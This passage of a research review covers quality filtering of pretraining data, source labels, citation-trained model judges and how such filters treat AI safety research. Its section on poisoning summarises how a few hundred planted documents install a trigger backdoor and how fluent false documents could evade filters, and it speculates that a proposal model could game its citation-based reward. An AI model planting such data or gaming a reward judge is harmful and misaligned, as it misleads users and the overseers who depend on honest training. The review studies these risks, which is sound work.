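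These scores leave little room for improvement, and the task hardly depends on whether an article is good. The most useful clues included "et al", "patients" and "fig", which appear in weak papers as often as in strong ones. The result therefore gives no reason to filter by citations, although doing so might still help a model learn facts from papers.

### Filtering too hard

A quality classifier can remove too much as well as too little. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained a series of models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that a GPT-3-style classifier had filtered more and more strictly. The filter involves some chance, so that a few low-scoring pages get through. In the usual software version of the random draw, it keeps a page with score $s$ (from 0 to 1) with probability

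$$P(\text{keep})=(2-s)^{-\alpha}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. With $\alpha=1$, a page that scores 0.9 has a 91% chance of staying and a page that scores 0 has a 50% chance. With $\alpha=8$, the chances fall to 47% and 0.4%.

Gao used six filter settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and on almost every task a model trained on less heavily filtered data did best. Every training set was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of data can't explain the fall. OpenAI had filtered even more strictly for GPT-3, discarding about 98.7%.

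Regressional Goodhart, the cause Gao suggests, can't fully explain why results got worse. In the earlier example with bell curves, higher-scoring artifacts were still better on average, so the highest-scoring pages must have some other fault. In a second experiment, the share of the training set that resembled books held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. This suggests the filter was removing whole kinds of good writing because they didn't look like the web pages in its reference corpus.

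Longpre and colleagues measured how the effect varied by subject. They filtered C4, a cleaned part of Common Crawl, with a classifier that Google had used for two of its models, then trained models on the filtered data and tested them on questions from several domains. The table shows the percentage change in performance compared with a model trained on all of C4.

| Share of C4 kept | Academic | Biomedical | Books | Wikipedia | All domains |
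|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring 91% | +6.4 | +6.1 | −2.2 | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| Best-scoring 84% | −0.3 | +3.7 | −4.0 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Best-scoring 73% | +1.0 | +1.8 | −3.5 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Best-scoring 46% | +0.8 | +1.7 | −6.7 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| Worst-scoring 73% | −2.7 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −5.0 | −3.1 |

Each row describes one model, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Still, removing only the worst 9% worked best on average, which fits Nait Saada and colleagues' finding that these classifiers are mainly good at rejecting bad text.

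The scores poorly predicted which subjects would benefit from filtering. Filtering hurt performance on questions about books, even though the classifier's reference corpus included books. Academic and biomedical writing received some of the lowest scores, but those subjects gained the most from mild filtering. A developer who relied on the scores alone might have dropped the research papers.

### When unfiltered data wins

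Gao's models read a fixed amount of text, and a developer who can only afford to read part of the web should obviously leave out the worst part. Mohri and colleagues asked what happens when computing power is no longer the limit. They compared datasets by the best result that any model could get from them:

$$\mathcal{L}^\star(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \ell\bigl(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N)\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training method, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps and $\ell$ the loss, which measures how poorly the trained model predicts new text. A large model can be trained for many passes over a small dataset, so the comparison requires searching for the best $M$ and $N$ separately for each dataset.

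The main experiment used a pool of 670 million tokens and the five filtered versions in the table above. The result depended on the size of the model:

- With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool lost to the four looser filters and showed no sign of catching up.
- With 330 million or more, it beat all five filters after enough training.
- With 1 billion, it reached the lowest loss in the experiment and overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the data.

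DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 14 million tokens of this pool, which is very little for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues also tested it with 100 million tokens. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

They also added junk to the training data. Extra web pages with their words scrambled hurt small models, but a model of 330 million parameters eventually did better with most amounts of scrambled text than with none. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn something from it. Random strings of letters contain nothing to learn, but they did less harm as models grew, probably because a large model has room to learn the junk separately from everything else.

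This doesn't mean that developers should stop filtering now. For the model with 1 billion parameters, training on the unfiltered pool beat training on RefinedWeb after about three passes when the pool had 2 billion tokens, and after about ten when it had 10 billion. The total amount of reading therefore grew faster than the pool. With the largest pool, a model with 80 million parameters never beat RefinedWeb.

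Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to all 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered Common Crawl would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest known training run (about $5\times10^{26}$) and ten times one forecast for 2030.

They made the estimate in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on 42 passes through the archive, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The largest model in the experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the largest pool was 24,000 times smaller than the full archive. The two estimates agree on total compute, but both extrapolate far beyond the experiments, so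 the direction of the result is much better supported than the number.

### False text that looks like good text

Mohri and colleagues note an exception to their result. Models can tolerate obvious junk, but false text that looks the same as high-quality text could still do harm. A model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong capital, even if the model is larger. Authors who game a filter produce this kind of text, because they make unsound work look sound.

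Their theory also shows when a filter helps. Suppose that a model answers a question according to the training texts most similar to it. As with the repository signals, the filter helps only if its likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that it keeps a larger share of the correct texts than of the false ones. If 80% of the relevant texts are correct, different filters would have these effects:

| Correct texts kept | False texts kept | Share correct afterwards |
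|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% |

In the second row, the false texts score as well as the correct ones, so the filter discards data without raising the share of correct texts. The third row could occur if people who plant false texts write them to suit the filter while honest authors write for their readers. Training on everything keeps the share at 80%, which is better than in the third row, but it leaves all the false texts in.

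Mohri and colleagues argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched it for keywords from exam questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For astronomy, the figures were 2.03 and 0.14.

This is reassuring about textbook facts, but less so about research. Many pages repeat a textbook fact, whereas a new result may appear in only one paper and a few articles about it. If that paper is false, nearly everything the model reads on the subject will be false too. The preprint that MIT disowned, for example, was written like a normal economics paper and described a supposed experiment that nobody else had run. The archive also predates 2023, so it contains little text written by language models. Mohri and colleagues leave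 open whether more such text would do harm.

### How few planted documents can matter

An attacker may need to plant only a few documents in training data to change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few planted documents. These documents made the models produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise.

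In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A hundred documents weren't enough at any size. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

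The number 250 may not apply to false research claims. Clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so nothing in it contradicts the planted documents. Thousands of accurate pages would contradict a false claim about a well-known drug, but there might be almost none to contradict one about an obscure compound.

The experiment also didn't test whether quality filters would have caught the documents. They might well have, because each document contained a long stretch of random text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied other kinds of planted text, including some meant to change what a model presents as true, and argues that these would probably get past most filters. It didn't test this either, but the argument is convincing, because a document that promotes a false belief can be fluent, well organised and on topic. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also showed that rewriting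 a page in Wikipedia's style is enough to raise its score.

Planted text can also appear in the sources that filters rate highest. The same paper estimates that someone who tampered with Wikipedia alone could affect up to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset. A classifier that uses Wikipedia as its example of good writing is unlikely to reject those pages.

Even a filter that discards 98% of the web selects pages by how closely they resemble trusted text. It protects against planted documents only to the extent that they resemble trusted text less than legitimate documents do.

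## Teaching models to use sources and citations as signals

A developer can keep documents with low scores instead of filtering them out, and put a label in front of every document, such as its web address or a quality score, so that the model can learn what to expect from each source. Later in training, developers can also use citations to reward the model for proposing research that other people seem likely to cite.

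### Source labels in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) trained models on documents that began with the name of the site they came from, such as en.wikipedia.org. The models had to predict only the text after this label. The last 10% of training used documents without labels, because models that had always seen labels did badly on text without them.

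A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without labels. The gain is small, but scores rise slowly late in training. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels cut the data needed by a third. They helped models of every size tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though the team had the resources to run each experiment only once.

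*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text with several kinds of label. Only full web addresses helped. With them, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Quality scores and topic labels gave no clear benefit, and adding a quality score to the address removed its benefit. The paper also tested Gao and colleagues' method, which gave the same average score as using no labels. This makes the size of the benefit uncertain, but it doesn't refute the earlier result because the two studies used different data and test software.

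The quality scores in that study had only three values, because they were whole numbers and the dataset kept only pages that scored 3 or more out of 5. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried the same scores on a finer scale, from 25 to 50, and saved as much training as with full addresses. The table shows average results on nine tests.

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
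|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| "https://" only | 46.6% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

Blank tokens (last row) contain no information about a document but produced almost half of the gain from full addresses, so the gain may not come entirely from information about the source. The model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so it had apparently learned to detect some aspect of quality from the text alone. Giving the model both the address and the fine score sped up early training but didn't improve the final result.

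### What the labels teach

Gao and colleagues replaced each site name with a random string and still got 56.7%. The model therefore needed to know only which documents came from the same site, not what "wikipedia" means. The researchers suggest two explanations, which their experiments can't distinguish. The model may learn which sources are useful and prioritise them, or it may organise what it reads better without learning anything about quality.

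Models come to associate real addresses with accuracy. When the team put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, in front of common-sense questions, the labelled model got 60.9% right. It got 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Addresses that the team made up to suit each test also raised the average across all ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%. Developers can therefore get better answers with little effort, but an address can influence a model even if the site doesn't exist.

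Training with labels can also keep a model from learning to work well without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this with artificial languages, which let the researchers control exactly what a label revealed. Each language had five sets of grammar rules, and each set came in two versions, giving 32 possible grammars. Labels showed which versions a sentence used, but half of the training sentences had no labels. The researchers then gave the model the start of an unlabeled sentence and measured how often it finished the sentence grammatically.

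| Symbols given | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When a label identifies the grammar, training does little to teach the model to recognise it from the first few symbols. Given a longer opening, the model can recover, and it sometimes does better than one trained without labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found a milder version of this pattern in English. Full URLs raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five solved examples, but only to 46.9% when it included none. The labels didn't lower the average on those short prompts, so the collapse in the artificial languages is probably an extreme case.

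### Learned trust in a source

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. The training text also included statements about who each alias was, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with another tag never did.

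The model then read statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions to show whether the statements were true. When asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those it had seen with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Because the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned which one to rely on from how reliable each had been earlier.

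A source's record could outweigh the evidence about a particular statement. When each tag was a correct guide for 95% of the people, the model absorbed false statements from the usually reliable source more than true statements from the other source. The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

One result doesn't fit the others. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag, and they can't explain why. They also used only toy data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effect matters for large models and real web text.

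If it does matter, it rewards agreement rather than truth, because a source counted as reliable here if it agreed with the rest of the training data. A site that repeats a common misconception would count as reliable, while a paper that corrects it might not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead models in this way. Someone could also build a good record by publishing accurate pages at one address, then add a false one.

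### Fake references and model judges

Developers often use language models as judges to compare other models' answers in tests and in training. A reference that sways such a judge takes almost no effort to produce. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) made fake references for its tests by having a model fill in a template with a random surname, a year, a suitable book title and a page number.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three judge models 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. They had another model add invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to each wrong answer, and left the right answer plain. They then tried warning the judge in the prompt about the bias toward answers with these additions, or asking it to review its verdict for bias.

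| Judge | Right answer chosen | After a warning | After reviewing its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The unwarned scores include questions that a judge would have got wrong anyway, so they don't show how many mistakes the citations caused. The effect of the warning is better evidence, because the answers stayed the same and only the prompt changed. But the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge could have scored 100% by rejecting every answer that cited anything. A warned judge might therefore wrongly mark down an honest author who cites real references.

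Reviewing the verdict worked less well than the warning because Claude Opus 4.6 typically recognised in its reviews that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased. Of the 106 pairs it initially got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28.

Citations can also make a model reject something true. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations in 220,564 prompts, and tested seven models on all or some of them. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the rate of false responses in every model. The rise was 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 22 for Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised the rate in six of the seven models.

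On false claims, invented citations lowered the error rate for the Llama, Claude and GPT models by 7 to 14 points and raised it slightly for three others. The lower error rates look more like suspicion than deference, since a model that doubts every claim with a citation will make fewer mistakes about false claims and more about true ones. If the models had simply deferred to citations, they should have accepted more of the true claims. Some suspicion was reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. Another language model graded the responses, but it agreed well with human graders on a sample of 1,500.

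The prestige of the journal named in an invented citation made no consistent difference to the citation's effect, and neither did the region suggested by the author's surname. Model reviewers, by contrast, showed a small preference for prestigious universities, perhaps because they were rating whole papers rather than checking a single claim.

Models seem to rank the labels that say who wrote or approved an answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) swapped such labels between two answers and measured how much the verdicts of model judges changed. The judges preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as machine-written, and both to answers of unknown origin. On one set of texts, swapping the human and machine labels shifted verdicts by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for a Gemini model. In a test with GPT-4o, an "expert" label had an even stronger effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026)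 compared endorsements from people at four levels of expertise on scientific, legal and medical questions, and found that models gave more weight to those from people with more expertise. Anyone can type "expert" in front of an answer, so a judge that sees these labels needs some way to verify them.

### A judge trained to predict citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses citations as the training target. Each of its 720,341 training pairs matches two papers by subfield and date and labels the more cited one as better. The more cited paper must lead by at least 8 citations and by 30% of its own count, so a paper with 20 citations can be paired with one that has 12 but not with one that has 15. About 83% of the pairs come from physics.

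The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of new papers with a wider gap of at least 32 citations. The judge had to choose correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score only 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so a strong general model can already predict citations about as well.

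The judge might have learned only to recognise famous authors or fashionable subjects. To test this, the team collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter, and another 245 pairs whose topics were very similar according to an embedding model. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so neither explanation accounts for the whole gain. But papers on similar topics can still differ in how fashionable their methods are.

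The judge also did better on papers and measures it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, measured by Altmetric | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints on bioRxiv | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The ICLR result is the most interesting because reviewers read the papers and are supposed to check the claims. It is also surprising, given how weakly citations correlate with reviewers' scores among accepted papers. The judge probably did well because the test was easy. The test used papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings and left out those on which reviewers disagreed most. The two papers being compared typically differed by 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge may be little help in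 comparing two ordinary submissions.

These results show that a model can predict citations fairly well from a title and abstract. The model isn't given the data, proofs or code, so its preference for a paper doesn't show that the paper is sound. If two papers had the same abstract and one reported invented results, the model couldn't tell them apart. Predicting citations more accurately wouldn't solve the problem, because citations are a poor guide to whether a result will replicate.

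Fake citations could affect the labels too. The 50 that researchers bought for an invented author far exceed the minimum gap of 8, so a similar purchase could reverse a pair's label if the citation database counted it. One reversed label among 720,341 would hardly matter, but a bias shared by many papers would matter.

### Rewarding ideas that the judge prefers

The team then used a judge to train another model to propose research. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It produces eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. Each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

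$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of proposals, and $s(o_i,o_j)$ is 1 if proposal $o_i$ beats $o_j$ and 0 otherwise. A proposal that beats five of the seven others gets a reward of 5/7, and training makes proposals like it more likely. The judge in this stage had only 4 billion parameters, and its accuracy on the main test was 77.3%.

Three other language models voted between proposals from the trained model and from the same model before training. The 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of the time, and still won 73.0% when its reward came from a judge with no citation training. Most of the improvement over an even 50% therefore came from training against a language model's preferences, and the judge's citation training added the other 8.5 points.

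The voters, like the judge, predicted which paper would have more citations, and nobody carried out the proposed studies. The win rate therefore shows that the model learned to write proposals that other language models expect to be cited more, not that it learned to propose better research.

The judge learned from abstracts of real papers, but it rewards abstracts of proposed studies. Researchers usually need some results before they can describe them in an honest abstract, whereas a proposal can promise results that nobody has obtained. If abstracts that report large gains or very general methods tend to attract citations, the model can earn a higher reward by promising both, however unlikely the study is to work. It could also learn to favour crowded topics over neglected ones, because more people could cite the paper.

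This would be a case of extremal Goodhart, because the judge would be scoring text unlike anything it had trained on. The training penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, but the penalty has a very small weight. The published results don't establish whether the model exploits the judge in these ways, and evaluators who share the judge's preferences would be unlikely to notice if it did.

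### The case for community feedback

The team argues that citations suit this task better than the alternatives. A program can check a mathematical answer or test code, but it can't check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Experts can compare ideas, but their time is expensive, most know only a few fields, and a small panel's judgments may reflect its members' tastes. Citations record the choices of many researchers over several years and already exist for millions of papers. Matching papers by field and date also removes some of the crudest biases.

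This is a good argument for using the judge to predict which work researchers will take up. Someone with 500 new abstracts to sort could reasonably use it to decide what to read first, as long as they then read the papers. Using the judge as a reward is riskier, because the model being trained keeps producing new text until it finds text the judge scores highly, and no reader corrects the judge during training.

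*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* acknowledges that influential papers can start with few citations, that matching can't remove every bias, and that such systems should assist human judgement rather than replace it. It also proposes carrying out some of the trained model's ideas in future work. Comparing the results with those of ideas from the untrained model would show whether the reward had improved the research or only the abstracts.

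## How the proxies treat AI safety research

The proxies in earlier sections work best on papers. Much research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, takes other forms. Researchers publish it at conferences and on arXiv, but also on laboratories' own web pages and on two online forums, LessWrong and the smaller, curated Alignment Forum. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) found that work on theory, human values and governance tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied work, such as research on language models, tended to appear on arXiv.

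One of the most prolific authors in theoretical AI safety research uses the pseudonym "Diffractor". A forum post by such an author would typically have no affiliation, arXiv link or citation file, so it could earn only the invented scorer's point for vocabulary. That point would be hard to earn if the post used new terms, as work in any new subfield does. The post would therefore score zero or one, regardless of its quality, out of a possible four.

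### What different searches find

Kirchner and colleagues gathered 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), along with blogs, reports and transcripts of talks. They found the arXiv papers mainly by extending existing bibliographies by hand. In their collection, the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected they had missed recent papers.

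To find them, the team trained a classifier on embeddings of titles and abstracts to distinguish the alignment papers from 1,679 other papers they cited. Given one paper of each kind, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75), compared with 50% for guessing. This was a hard test because alignment papers often cite closely related AI research. The classifier reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

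The team then ran the classifier on arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept papers that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as it had gathered by hand. Kirchner and colleagues describe the errors only in general terms, saying that the classifier found "a large portion" of the known alignment papers. Suppose that 2% of the section's papers are about alignment, and that the classifier keeps half of those and 5% of the rest. Of every 10,000 papers, it would keep 100 alignment papers and 490 others, so only 17% of the papers it kept would be about alignment. The real share could be much higher, but a good score on a balanced test doesn't guarantee that.

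A database of AI safety papers, released in 2026, used citations to find candidates. Its creator first had a language model search for safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. The creator then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. The model classified them and read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were safety research. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

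This method favours authors who cite the same papers as everyone else. Someone who builds mainly on forum posts may not cite three of the original 350 papers, as the first step requires. The creator acknowledges that the starting list biases the database and that it contains too few blog posts and other work without an arXiv version. An author could easily add three such references, but the model would still have to classify the paper as being about safety.

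The database also missed everything from the online journal *Distill* and two papers from Transformer Circuits, a site that publishes research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). A former member of the Transformer Circuits team pointed out that the arXiv copies of its papers have almost no citations, probably because readers cite the originals. Anyone who sorted the database by citations could therefore overlook these papers even if the database included them.

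Another study from 2026 counted conference papers instead of citations. It used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, covering those accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model labeled 2,328 of them as safety research. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The coverage is very uneven, however. The count included 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on AI control, which develops ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. It included 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave to study the behaviour. These numbers are probably slightly low, because each paper received only one topic label, so a control paper could have been counted as monitoring or red-teaming (searching for ways to make a system fail).

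Theoretical work is also scarce among the conference papers. Only 27, about 1%, were on agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. When Kirchner and colleagues sorted their arXiv papers and forum posts into five groups, the largest was theoretical foundations, with 988 of about 3,200 articles. The categories don't match exactly and the field has changed since 2022, but the gap is so large that a filter for conference papers probably removes most of this branch of research.

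### How definitions change the count

Even researchers who search the same conferences disagree about what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety with AI ethics, which focuses more on present harms such as discrimination. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety terms included distinctive ones such as "power-seeking", but also "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any machine-learning paper.

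In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety terms caught 91% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41%. The ethics terms caught 80%, with a false-positive rate of 56%. The false-positive rates must be lower for ordinary papers, because the two lists together matched only 13% of all NeurIPS papers. Roytburg and Miller then had a language model check the 11,831 papers that matched a term, and it rejected almost half of them. Two people reviewed 120 of its decisions and agreed with at least 90% of them.

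Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition based on the safety policies of leading AI companies. It covers misuse, loss of control and other risks from highly capable systems, while general work on reliability and explanation goes into a separate class. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers with the earlier study to compare the labels:

| Label in the earlier study | New label: safety | New label: ethics | New label: reliability | New label: general machine learning |
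|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 27% | 10% | 31% | 32% |
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 5% | 81% | 5% | 10% |

The two studies largely agree about ethics, but filtering by Silva and Oduro's definition would reject almost three-quarters of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research. Both definitions are reasonable, since robustness matters for self-driving cars, but someone worried about a model escaping human control may not want thousands of papers on image classifiers.

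The collections also differ in where they looked and how they chose:

| Collection | Where it looked | How it chose | Safety research found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | arXiv, forums and other sites | Bibliographies, then a classifier | 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 forum posts, plus 4,621 papers from the classifier |
| 2026 database | Mostly arXiv | Citations, then a language model | Nearly 4,000 papers |
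| 2026 conference count | Three conferences | A language model | 2,328 papers |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences | Search terms, then a language model | 2,874 papers, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | A language model in two stages | 2,182 papers |

The conference count and the study by Silva and Oduro agree closely on growth, with safety making up 6.1% and 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, respectively. But both used DeepSeek models and almost the same four classes, so they may share mistakes. Silva and Oduro also had a model from another family repeat part of the work. After weighting the sample to match the whole collection, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. This shows that different models apply the definition consistently, but not that the definition is right.

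Silva and Oduro argue that the boundary between safety and ethics determines whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts, and none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result is partly due to the method, because the definition classifies most research on social bias as ethics. In a separate check of the wording of 254 papers about race, they found only 3 that described racial harm in safety terms. The rest included studies showing that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English. A search for safety research could miss these studies even though they report a fault in a safety measure.

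### Search terms and blocklists in training data

A few search terms can determine a model's training data. For *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched arXiv for ten phrases, including "AI risk" and "AI alignment problem", and took up to five abstracts for each. These abstracts, at most 50 in total, supplied the ideas for 700 threatening images. The team used the images to train models that read both images and text, hoping to make the models more cautious.

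The accuracy of the abstracts hardly mattered, because the team wanted threatening scenes rather than reliable findings. The same search would be a poor way to choose texts for teaching a model about safety research, because it would miss papers that discuss the same problems without using the chosen phrases and would never return a forum post.

The text developers select for training can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI, then asked them to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. After pretraining, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for one trained with most text about AI removed. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well cut the rate to 9%.

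The blocklist that removed text about AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The team notes that this text ranges from science fiction to technical safety papers, so a developer trying to remove stories about evil robots could also remove research on preventing harm.

Two meanings of quality can conflict here, because a sound paper about deceptive models might still be bad training data. In the same experiment, adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%. After further training, however, the model trained on those documents made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. These results come from multiple-choice questions and synthetic documents, so real safety papers could have a different effect.

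### Capability research with a safety label

Funders and the public want AI to be safe, which gives authors and companies a reason to present other work as safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title's term for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They describe three ways it happens:

- People assume that work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety.
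- Companies report safety scores that rise with capability in order to appear responsible.
- Researchers describe capability work in safety terms to appeal to grantmakers.

Ren and colleagues argue for these explanations but don't count how often each occurs. They measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) follow general capability. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then correlated this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

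| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.96 |
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising models on hard tasks | 0.89 |
| MT-Bench | Agreement with human preferences | 0.79 |
| RMS calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
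| WMDP, biology questions | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Tests of general capability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three safety tests look much like capability tests. The Brier score and the RMS calibration error have the same stated purpose but give opposite impressions. For a model that states a confidence $C$ and is right a share $P$ of the time at that confidence, the Brier score is

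$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P-C)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(1-P)\bigr]}_{\text{falls as accuracy rises above 50\%}}$$

and lower is better. A model that always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24. One that says 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09. Both know their own limits perfectly, and the second scores better only because it gets more answers right. A company could report this as a safety improvement after simply training a larger model. The RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term alone, so it doesn't have this flaw.

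A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may really be safer in some respects, and researchers can test a safety method fairly by comparing a single model's results before and after applying it. Ren and colleagues reply that norms for controlling for capability are weak. In image recognition research, for example, later work dropped a measure that had corrected for it. They recommend that new safety tests report their correlation with capability, which would let readers judge for themselves.

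Later studies suggest that the word "safety" on a test reveals little about what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed safety tests and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

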